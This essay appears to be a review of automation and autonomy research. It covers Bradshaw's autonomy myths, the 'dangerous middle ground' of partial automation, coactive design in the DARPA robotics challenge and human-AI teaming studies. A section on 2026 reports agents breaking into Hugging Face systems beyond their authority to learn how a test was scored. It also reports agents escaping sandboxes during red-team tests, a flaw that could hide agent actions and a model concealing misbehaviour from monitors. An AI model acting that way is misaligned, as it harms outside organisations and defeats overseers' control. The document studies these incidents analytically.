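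A more basic gap is the lack of a human comparison. The original authors took months to write their papers, and nobody gave a capable researcher the same question and six days. That researcher might also have written a paper that deserved rejection. The agents had unspent budgets, so time probably wasn't their main problem, but we can't tell how far they fell short of a person in the same position.

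OpenAI's plan for an automated AI researcher by March 2028 depends on closing this gap, at least if the system is to choose its own questions. The gap may not have to close completely, because, as Kirgis and colleagues point out, much progress in AI could come from raising a well-defined score, which agents already do well. The experiment also predates Astra, and the ARC-AGI-3 results are a reason not to assume that a weakness from the summer persists.

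### The reasons for not wanting it

Bradshaw and colleagues conclude from their table of automation's side effects that "increased automation isn't always desirable", which is a weaker and safer claim than one about full autonomy. They also point out that efficient technology doesn't reduce workload accordingly, but that isn't clearly a drawback. If technology lets a hospital treat twice as many patients with equally busy staff, the hospital has probably got what it wanted.

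The article gives two better reasons elsewhere. One is fragility, the risk of disastrous failure outside the competence envelope. This matters most when failures are hard to reverse or when many copies of a machine share the same weakness. A thousand cars running the same software might all make the same mistake on the same morning, which would rarely happen with a thousand drivers who each have their own bad habits.

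The other reason is responsibility. Bradshaw and colleagues argue that people hold only other people responsible for consequences, and that only people decide how much authority a machine gets. They say this in one sentence about the first myth and don't return to it when they discuss full autonomy. It may be their strongest argument, because a machine can't pay compensation, lose its licence or feel ashamed.

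But the argument doesn't show that a person has to take part in each decision. Passengers ride in lifts without an attendant, and the owner or maker is held responsible for an accident. Responsibility requires someone who chose to deploy the machine, could have found out what it might do, and can be held accountable for it. These conditions are harder to meet as machines become less predictable, so the argument is strongest against machines whose behaviour nobody could have foreseen.

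Keeping a person nominally in charge can even make responsibility less fair, because a driver who has spent months learning that he needn't intervene may get the blame when he doesn't. Breaking Defense's *Artificial Stupidity* recounts the death of Joshua Brown, whose Tesla drove into a lorry while its Autopilot feature was on. The car's sensors apparently couldn't distinguish the white trailer from the bright sky, and Brown, who had got used to driving with his hands off the wheel, didn't brake either. The US road safety regulator held Tesla blameless, though a second agency was still investigating. Paul Scharre, a defence analyst, says arrangements like this give "the illusion of human judgment".

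### The dangerous middle ground

Many of the drawbacks in the table arise only because a person is still involved. For example, a pilot can lose track of the autopilot's mode, which can't happen if there is no pilot. The table is therefore partly an argument against partial automation, and someone could use it to argue for full automation.

John Hawley, the Army psychologist who investigated the Patriot shootdowns, described a "dangerous middle ground" between manual control and full, reliable automation. The second shootdown is an example. After the first, according to Breaking Defense, the Army took the launchers off automatic fire but left the engagement software in automatic mode. When a false report of an incoming missile appeared, an officer ordered the crews to bring their launchers to "ready", or prepare to fire. This reconnected the launchers to the software, which fired and killed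 a US Navy pilot. The arrangement would have been safer if the crews had had more control or had better understood how little they had. Full automation with the same faulty software would have been no better, since the Patriot was in automatic mode when it destroyed the British Tornado.

In 2009, the crew of Air France flight 447 was caught unprepared when the autopilot handed over control. The airspeed sensors had frozen, and the autopilot switched itself off. The crew never worked out what had happened, and a co-pilot kept pulling back on the stick until the aircraft stalled. The crash killed all 228 people on board.

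A simple model shows how a better machine can lead to more crashes. Let f be the number of times per kilometre that a car meets a situation it can't handle, and m the share of those situations in which the driver fails to step in. The crash rate is then f × m. Suppose that people driving without any automation crash once every million kilometres. The figures here are invented:

| | Car needs rescuing | Driver fails to step in | Result |
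|---|---|---|---|
| Early system, alert driver | Every 10,000 km | 0.5% of the time | One crash per 2 million km |
| Better system, bored driver | Every 100,000 km | 20% of the time | One crash per 500,000 km |
| No driver | Every 2 million km | Always | One crash per 2 million km |

The better system needs the driver's help a tenth as often, but the driver is 40 times as likely to miss the moment when it does. Crashes are therefore four times as frequent as with the worse system, and twice as frequent as with no automation.

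Young and Stanton propose avoiding this range. Under their "cliff-edge" principle, designers hold automation back until it can take over a whole task with perfect reliability, then switch in one step. Until then, designers use the same technology to inform people. For example, a car could use its radar to warn the driver that the gap ahead is closing, instead of adjusting the speed itself as adaptive cruise control does. Young and Stanton exempt tasks that need little conscious thought or are beyond human ability, such as traction control and the constant corrections that keep some fighter jets in the air.

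This advice conflicts with that of Bradshaw and colleagues, who want designers to raise a machine's competence and freedom together. Doing this gradually means passing through the middle ground. The two groups largely agree about what goes wrong there, but Bradshaw and colleagues think better teamwork can fix it, while Young and Stanton think it is better to avoid the middle ground.

Perfect reliability is too strict a condition. In the model, a driverless car becomes safer than an ordinary one as soon as it fails less often than people crash. No test could prove perfect reliability anyway, because after n kilometres without a failure, one can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 3/n per kilometre. A car that had driven 30 million kilometres without a failure might still fail once every 10 million. Young and Stanton themselves cite a RAND estimate that cars only slightly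 safer than human drivers could save hundreds of thousands of lives over 15 to 30 years. Warnings might save some of those lives, but they don't help a driver who is drunk or asleep.

Their paper is a short review without new data, and the consensus it describes is less solid than it sounds. It lists de Winter and colleagues among the supporters of its approach, but the three disagree about whether a driver and a car should steer together, each applying force to the wheel, or take turns. Their compromise is that steering together works better in moderately complex surroundings and taking turns works better in simple ones. Both approaches are in the middle ground. They also mention experiments in which automation improved drivers' awareness of the road, which can happen when drivers have a reason to stay attentive. So m doesn't have to rise as f falls, although it's risky to count on every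 customer being motivated.

Jumping straight to full automation is also difficult in practice because developers need experience to get there. They can gain some of it by putting trained test drivers in cars that aren't yet for sale, which keeps ordinary customers from having to use partial automation but doesn't eliminate that stage.

Some machines have to act alone, such as a spacecraft too far away to receive timely advice or a defence against missiles that arrive in seconds. Bradshaw and colleagues accept this in their conclusion, where they refer to times when unsupervised activity is "desirable or necessary". They are right that full autonomy isn't always desirable, but that leaves open how a designer should recognise the cases where it is. Following the middle-ground argument, the designer could compare a machine working alone with the people who would actually supervise it, who may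 be tired and distracted, rather than with ideal supervisors.

### Whether to build fully autonomous agents

AI agents have revived the question in a different form. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) defines a fully autonomous agent as one that can write and run its own code beyond limits that people have set in advance. Because this definition depends on control rather than competence, a very weak model with no restrictions could meet it, while a highly capable one in a locked environment would not.

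Mitchell and colleagues rank agents in five levels. At the lowest level, a model's output has no effect on what a program does next. At the second, the model chooses between paths. At the third, it decides how to use a tool, and at the fourth, it decides which steps to take and when to stop. At the highest level, it creates and runs new code. Mitchell and colleagues also collect claims about what agents can do, sort them under 14 values such as privacy, safety and efficiency, and consider how each changes as people give up more control.

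They conclude that risk rises with autonomy. A developer who supplies all of an agent's tools can block some of them, but an agent that writes its own tools can cause breaches the developer never considered. Mistakes can also build on each other over many steps. As a warning, they describe a false alarm in 1980, when computers indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were heading for North America. People discovered the error by checking other warning systems.

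Their claim to have found "no clear benefit" in full autonomy is harder to accept. In their own analysis, agents become more helpful as their autonomy increases, and potentially more efficient and relevant to their users. They may mean that the last step adds no benefit over the one below it, but coding agents are useful largely because they write and run new code. They also make judgements about each value without measuring how often harm occurs at each step.

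What a ban on full autonomy would cover depends on the phrase about limits set in advance, which their table omits from its description of the top step. Without that phrase, the agents that wrote the two rejected research papers were fully autonomous, and so is any programming assistant that runs its own code. Banning all of these would be extreme. With the phrase included, developers could still let agents write code inside an environment that the agents can't leave. That position is much more reasonable, but it depends on the environment actually containing them.

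### The incidents and pauses of 2026

An environment of this kind failed in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of the AI platform Hugging Face during a security test. METR investigated and reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part. It judged that they were mainly trying to find out how the test would be scored. Their goal was therefore connected with their assignment, but nobody had authorised the means they used.

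OpenAI restricted its agents and paused some training for two weeks, but in September a configuration error gave another research model limited internet access. The company then stopped training its most capable models. It resumed on 1 October, 11 days later, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, teams of agents tested the new defences by trying to escape, and some succeeded. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses they found and reported that none had given agents an easy way to reach the internet undetected.

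The safety organisations METR and Redwood Research reported on 22 October that a pilot review earlier in the year had also found several weaknesses, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), OpenAI told the two organisations that it had fixed every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this. OpenAI had also informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. The activity was therefore widespread, but the number of organisations doesn't measure how much harm it did.

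Meanwhile, the companies' heads had begun to call for a slower pace. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, did so in September, and on 30 November he announced that Anthropic had put off pre-training its next model until at least January (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). Pre-training is the first stage of training and gives a model its basic abilities. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) describes a delay of at least six weeks, which Amodei attributed to a decision to require stronger safeguards, not to any incident. Anthropic moved dozens of engineers from improving its models' capabilities to safety and monitoring, and was moving over 100 more employees.

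Amodei also asked for a federal law, with risk assessments before each new round of training, compulsory testing, and independent experts working inside the companies. A few hours later Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than people an AI may become.

EconoTimes' *Big AI wants to slow down AI research* (2026) asks whether the September call was about safety or strategy. It could be both. Rules that a large company can easily afford may keep out smaller rivals, and Anthropic had first sold shares to the public only 11 days before Amodei's announcement. The delay also doesn't cover smaller research projects, and the company decides when to end it. Still, postponing a flagship model is costly, and Amodei has promised to extend the delay if the safeguards aren't ready.

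These pauses go further than anything in the 2013 article. When NASA didn't fully trust its Mars rovers, it limited what they were free to do but not their abilities. Anthropic is holding back abilities, at least for a while, which makes sense only if it doubts that restrictions on a more capable model would work.

### Poor teamwork and loss of control

Bradshaw and colleagues worried mostly that autonomous machines would do a job badly or make it harder for everyone else. The concern in 2026 is that agents may do what they set out to do very well, in ways that nobody allowed. The difference affects what a designer should do:

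| | Poor performance at work | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| What goes wrong | The machine reaches the limits of its ability, or people can't follow what it is doing | The machine gets a result by exceeding its authority |
| Effect of a more capable machine | Fewer failures, if people can still work with it | More ways around restrictions |
| Who may suffer | Mostly the people doing the work and those they serve | Also organisations with no connection to the work |
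| Main remedies | Clearer signals, training and better design of the whole job | Isolation, monitoring that the machine can't evade, and pauses |

The two problems overlap because someone watching for either needs to know what the machine is doing. Bradshaw and colleagues complain that a machine is frustrating or even dangerous if it doesn't respond to human direction when something goes wrong. An agent that hides its actions is hard for people to observe.

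But the clearer signals that Bradshaw and colleagues ask for won't help much with an agent that conceals its misbehaviour, as GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes did in METR's tests. The July attack also complicates their call for machines that can "work together with people and other systems", because machines can work well together in teams that people didn't put together and don't control. Hundreds of agents cooperated effectively in that attack, which made it worse.

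## Designing machines for joint work with people

Bradshaw and colleagues end their article by asking for machines that can work interdependently with people as well as alone, which is nearly the opposite of agents that cooperate with each other and leave people out. They suggest that in fast, shared work, few things are more troublesome than a colleague who does every task well alone but can't coordinate with anyone. They want smoother handovers between people and machines, but some work, such as carrying a sofa downstairs together, has no handovers because everyone is doing it at once.

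The 2013 article doesn't explain how to build such a machine. Two of its authors, Johnson and Bradshaw, took up that question with four other researchers in *Coactive Design* (2014). They argue that the usual advice on teamwork, such as having clear roles and communicating well, is too abstract for engineers writing control software, and they offer a method instead.

### Interdependence

The method starts from capacity, which is everything a person or machine needs to do an activity competently alone, including knowledge, skills and resources. To fetch a can of soda, a robot must be able to find the fridge, open it and pick out the right can, and it needs enough battery to get back. The robot is independent if it has all of these and dependent if it lacks any. Independence in this sense is close to what the 2013 article calls self-sufficiency.

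Johnson and colleagues define interdependence as the set of complementary relationships that two or more parties use to manage the dependencies in a joint activity. In their example, a guide dog helps a blind person navigate, but the person then needs a way to tell the dog where to go. Each solution can create another dependency, so a designer has to keep checking for new ones.

Some dependencies are "hard", meaning the work can't happen unless someone meets them. For example, a robot that can lift at most 50 pounds needs help with a heavier box. Others are "soft", meaning help is optional but useful, as when one worker tells another that it has started to rain. Johnson and colleagues say good teams differ from great ones mostly in how they handle soft dependencies, but they offer this as an observation and don't measure it.

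The distinction between hard and soft dependencies helps with the fifth myth, that full autonomy removes the need for collaboration. Better machines will gradually remove hard dependencies, as when a stronger robot no longer needs help with the box. The same robot might still benefit from hearing about the rain. But soft help takes attention. A warning that takes five seconds of someone's attention and can save a ten-minute delay is worth giving only if it prevents the delay more than once in 120 times. As machines get better at noticing things themselves, some of this help will stop being worth the interruption.

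### Observability, predictability and directability

People and machines can manage these relationships only if each can follow and influence what the other is doing. Johnson and colleagues break this down into three requirements:

- Observability means that a partner can see the relevant parts of one's status and of what one knows about the task, the team and the surroundings.
- Predictability means that one's actions are regular enough for a partner to rely on when planning.
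- Directability means that a partner can influence one's behaviour, whether by a command, a suggestion or a warning.

An older robot designed by the engineer Terrence Fong illustrates all three. It could steer around obstacles, but it couldn't always tell whether something in its path was passable. When it was unsure, it sent a picture and a yes-or-no question to the operator's handheld computer. The picture made the obstacle observable, and the answer directed the robot. The operator could also count on the robot to ask before driving on, and so didn't have to watch it constantly. If no answer came in time, the robot decided for itself. Waymo's cars now consult their remote assistants in much the same way.

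In Fong's design, only the person helps the robot. Johnson and colleagues want help to go both ways, so that a machine can also detect something the operator has missed or work out a route faster than she can.

They want designers to provide just enough of the three to support the particular relationships the designer has chosen, because too much information can be as bad as too little. This is more demanding than a general call for transparency, because the designer has to work out who needs to see what, and when.

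### The analysis, step by step

The designer first breaks the job into subtasks and lists the capacities that each one requires. She then lists who could perform each subtask, with everyone else as a possible assistant, and gives each of them a colour. The colours mean different things for the two roles:

| Colour | The one doing the subtask | The one assisting |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Can do it | Could make it more efficient |
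| Yellow | Can do it, but not reliably | Could make it more reliable |
| Orange | Can do only part of it | Has to help |
| Red | Can't do it | Can't help |

A yellow performer beside a yellow assistant, for example, indicates a soft relationship that might be worth supporting. For each relationship the designer decides to support, she writes down what the partners must be able to observe, predict and direct before she chooses a display or an algorithm. After building the new feature, she goes back to the table, because the feature may have changed the other relationships.

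Johnson and colleagues used the method in the Virtual Robotics Challenge, a 2013 competition run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. Teams remotely operated a simulated humanoid robot called Atlas in a disaster scenario. One of the three tasks was to pick up a hose, attach it to a spigot and turn a valve. The network delayed signals by at least half a second. For picking up the hose, the analysis came out roughly like this:

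| Subtask | Robot | Operator | What the team built |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognise the hose | Can't | Can, easily | A virtual hose that the operator drags onto the real one |
| Step without falling | Can | Can contribute very little | Reliable automatic walking |
| Position the hand | Not reliably | Not reliably | Tools that let either of them do it |
| Check the grasp | Can't | Can, with the right view | A 3D scene that the operator can look at from any side |

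Balance had to be fully automatic because a remote correction would arrive too late. A body with its weight a metre above its feet that starts to tip from a lean of 2 degrees is leaning by about 5 degrees half a second later. The method therefore doesn't always lead to more human involvement. Here it led the team to put a lot of effort into the walking software and none into software for recognising hoses, which the operator could do better. This saved useful time, as they had nine months to prepare.

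Some of the tools met several requirements at once. The robot's estimate of its own position drifted as it moved, and the operator could see the drift because the virtual hose slid away from the real one on the screen. The operator corrected the estimate by dragging the virtual hose back, and did so 34 times over the five hose runs. A pair of virtual arms showed each movement before the robot made it, in green if the robot could reach the position and red if it couldn't.

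The operator gave 99% of arm commands through the virtual arms. The team had also kept an awkward older method that controls each joint separately, and the operator used it for the other 1%. Without it, the team would have failed three of the five runs, but a designer who removed rarely used features would have removed it.

### Automating the grasp

The team learned most from trying to leave the operator out. They recorded the movements of a successful grasp and lift as a script, then had the robot replay it from start to finish. The replay failed often enough to frustrate them. The robot couldn't check its own grasp, and the script gave the operator no chance to check it either.

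In the next version, the robot played the script one step at a time and displayed each step beforehand. The operator could see a failure coming, but could only abort and record a new script. The script became useful only when the team also met the third requirement, directability, by letting the operator change, repeat or skip a step.

In the competition, the team used about ten scripts in each hose run. Half of the 50 scripts ran without intervention. In an average run, the operator paused scripts nine times to check on them and made seven corrections. Eight scripts still failed at their tasks, and the team recovered each time.

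If each script fails 16% of the time (8 in 50) and any failure ends the run, the chance of getting through ten scripts is 0.84¹⁰, or about 17%. This assumes that failures are independent and that every script is essential. It probably still overstates the robot's chances, because the 16% is the failure rate with the operator's corrections. For nine runs in ten to finish without recovery, each script's failure rate would have to fall to about 1%.

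### What a winning team can show

Twenty-six teams from eight countries qualified for the competition. The authors' team, from the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition, came first with 52 of 60 points, ahead of Worcester Polytechnic Institute with 39 and MIT with 34. DARPA had restricted bandwidth to encourage autonomous solutions, and the winning team chose to accept a penalty for using more.

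Johnson and colleagues credit their design approach for their success. That may be right, but the team's own account can't establish it, because nobody tested the same robot and engineers without the method. They admit that a creative designer could have invented the same tools without it. The three versions of the script are better evidence than the victory, because the people and the robot stayed the same while the design changed. However, the team gives no failure rates for the first two versions.

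The scores also fit another explanation. The two leading teams each fell 12 times, while the teams in eighth and ninth place fell 27 and 29 times. Across the nine teams in the published results, the rank correlation between points and falls is −0.81, so teams that fell less usually scored more. The winners may have done well largely because of their walking software, which the operator couldn't help with. But walking software can't fully explain the scores, because Worcester fell as often as the winners and finished 13 points behind them. Operators could also prevent some falls by choosing a better route.

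Keeping a person involved was evidently not enough to win. TRACLabs, a rival team that kept its operator in the loop as much as possible, came fourth in the virtual round, then sixth and ninth in the two later rounds, which used real robots.

Teams in the 2015 finals divided the work between people and robots in different ways. The Robot Report describes nine people controlling a single robot, Momaro, during different tasks, one of them wearing a virtual reality headset. MIT, whose operators could point to a lever and leave the robot to do the rest, finished seventh. But scores also depended on factors that had little to do with how a team shared the work. According to ASME's *5 Lessons from the DARPA Robotics Challenge*, a joint team from Worcester and Carnegie Mellon earned 14 of 16 points over two days without a fall, and failed both attempts at the drilling task because of a program design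 error and an arm hardware failure.

An outside study of the finals gives the approach some support. *Analysis of human–robot interaction at the DARPA Robotics Challenge Finals* (Norton, Ober and colleagues, 2017) compared how each team's operators worked with how often the team attempted tasks, how long the tasks took and what went wrong. Teams did better when they balanced the operator's abilities with the robot's, and when their displays combined several sensors and offered different viewpoints. That fits the experience with the hose, where the operator gave 87% of commands from the movable 3D view. These findings are correlations, and teams with good displays may have done better simply because they had good engineers.

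Tony Stentz, who led another Carnegie Mellon team to third place, said in MIT Technology Review's *Why Robots and Humans Struggled with DARPA's Challenge* that the real advance was people and robots working together, each doing what they are good at. This is close to the old lists of what people and machines do best, which Bradshaw and colleagues criticise. Gill Pratt, who organised the challenge for DARPA, cautioned that the robots' automation was still quite limited. The competition is therefore good evidence that people can compensate for a machine's limitations, but much weaker evidence about whether they improve the performance of a more capable machine.

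### Are people and machines better together?

Bradshaw and colleagues quote with approval the Defense Science Board's statement that "the best capabilities result from the coordination and collaboration of humans and machines", but the largest test of a similar claim contradicted it.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, searched for experiments that measured performance on a task by people alone, by AI alone and by both together. Of 5,126 papers, 74 qualified, all published between January 2020 and June 2023. These reported 106 experiments and 370 results. The researchers registered their plan in advance, which makes it harder to choose a method after seeing the results.

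They expressed each result as Hedges' g, which is the difference between two average scores divided by how widely the scores vary. The combination did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). If scores follow a bell curve, the combination's average score would fall at about the 41st percentile of scores for the better partner working alone. Malone told MIT Sloan that many people would have expected the combination to be quite a bit better.

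The average hides large differences:

| Experiments | Combination compared with the better of the two alone (g) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| Choosing between set options | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| Creating open-ended content | 0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| AI better than people alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
| People better than AI alone | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |

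The gain for creative tasks could be due to chance, since it is based on only 34 results, but the difference between creative tasks and decisions is statistically significant.

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that it matters who is better alone because someone who is good at a task may also be good at recognising bad advice. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's advice. They describe a group of experiments with the same interface and an AI that was always 73% accurate. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI, which was worse than the AI alone. In classifying pictures of birds, people scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI, which was better than either the people or the AI alone.

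If people's mistakes were independent of the AI's, then in the hotel task people picked the right answer in an estimated 60% of the cases where only one of the two was right. Always siding with the AI would have been right in 69% of those cases. On the same assumption, people picked correctly in about 86% of such cases in the bird task, compared with 61% if they had always trusted themselves.

This complicates coactive design, where a person gets a yellow cell in the table if their help could make a subtask more reliable. A person who is right about hotel reviews 55% of the time has some useful knowledge, yet involving her made the result worse. Designers should therefore treat a yellow cell as a prediction and test it.

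Vaccaro and colleagues also found that showing people an explanation or the AI's level of confidence made no significant difference on average. Both look like simple forms of observability. Johnson and colleagues could answer that information helps only if it fits a particular decision, and that seeing more helps little when a person can only accept or reject an answer. Their script also needed directability. This reply is fair as long as they don't use it to explain away every failure.

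The experiments also leave out the cases where joint work should help most, because each one had to include a score for the person alone and for the AI alone. That excludes tasks that neither could do without the other, such as the one with the hose, which Atlas couldn't recognise and the operator wasn't there to pick up. The review also measured performance on the task, not responsibility or safety. Vaccaro and colleagues accept that beating people alone may be the relevant standard where law or ethics rules out full automation.

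Their recommendation is closer to function allocation than to coactive design. They think many of the decisions would have gone better if the AI had done only the parts at which it was clearly superior. Only three of the experiments divided the work in advance like this. On average, the human and AI together did better than either alone (g = 0.22), but the confidence interval runs from −0.42 to 0.87, so it is still unclear whether dividing the work this way helps.

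The systems in these experiments are now old. If the pattern holds, AI will do better alone on more decisions as it improves, and giving a person the final decision will more often make the result worse. But the results vary so much that the average is a poor guide to any one system. Almost 98% of the variation between them is not due to chance, and task type and relative skill explain only part of it.

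### The dispute over teammates

Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, shares much of the 2013 article's criticism of autonomy and quotes it approvingly. But Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, rejects the idea of computers as "teammates, collaborators, or co-active partners", and names Johnson and colleagues as its advocates. He thinks designers will make better use of features that people lack, such as advanced sensors and information-rich displays, if they stop thinking of the computer as a partner. He also wants it to be clear that people are responsible for what happens.

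Shneiderman proposes a diagram with automation on one axis and human control on the other, since he argues that a system can have high levels of both. Sheridan and Verplank's scale implies that more of one means less of the other. A modern camera sets its own focus and exposure, yet the photographer decides what to shoot and when. Some surgical robots give surgeons finer control than their hands would. He places most work that is difficult and poorly understood in the corner where automation and control are both high. He makes exceptions for airbags and pacemakers, which have to act too quickly for anyone to intervene, and for playing the piano, where the point is to do it oneself.

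Bradshaw and colleagues agree with Shneiderman that only people can bear responsibility. The sharper difference seems to be over who may direct whom. Johnson and colleagues want people and machines to influence each other, while Shneiderman describes people steering and computers supporting them. Yet he also warns against too much human control. He recommends some machines that overrule people, such as locks that stop a drunk driver from starting a car and systems that prevent train drivers from taking curves too fast.

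The hose interface seems to have no feature that Shneiderman would have to remove, because it combines high automation with high human control. The operator could see what the robot was about to do and change it, while software kept the robot balanced and worked out its arm movements. The two sides would probably build similar machines, at least for tasks like this.

Calling a machine a "teammate" could still matter for the people who use it. Someone who thinks of it that way may expect it to understand the purpose of the work, mention problems without being asked and share the blame. Researchers could test this fairly easily by giving two groups the same software, described differently, and comparing how many of its mistakes each group catches.

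### Applying the method to AI agents

The analysis could also apply to software such as the billing agent described earlier, but it needs an addition. Suppose the agent has to repair the program that charges some customers twice. It can probably find the cause faster than an engineer, so her help with that step is optional. The agent can also write the repair, but the engineer may know that another department relies on the old behaviour. She so needs to see which parts of the program the agent plans to change, and to be able to stop it before it changes them.

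Someone then has to decide which customers get refunds. The agent may be able to draw up the list, which would earn it a green cell, but the company might not let it pay out money. The colours show only what each party is able to do. Johnson and colleagues count rules and authority among the reasons for interdependence, but a designer who works only from the colours could miss them. A second mark showing what each party is allowed to do would fix this.

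The colours are also harder to fill in than they were for Atlas. The engineers had built most of the robot's abilities themselves and knew it couldn't recognise a hose. A company that rents a general-purpose model has to find out by trial what the model can do, and the answers may change with the next version.

Experienced users of Claude Code seem to have arrived at something like this arrangement on their own, since they tend to watch the agent and interrupt it instead of approving each step. This suggests that they value observability and directability, but it doesn't show that they get better results.

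A company could test whether joint work helps by randomly assigning similar software repairs to four arrangements. In the first, an engineer works alone, and in the second, an AI agent does. In the third, the engineer can only accept or reject the agent's finished repair, as in most of the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues collected. In the fourth, she can read and edit the agent's plan, watch its progress and step in at any point. The company would compare the hours she spent and the faults left in the program a few months later. If the fourth arrangement did no better than the agent alone, her time would be better spent on other work.
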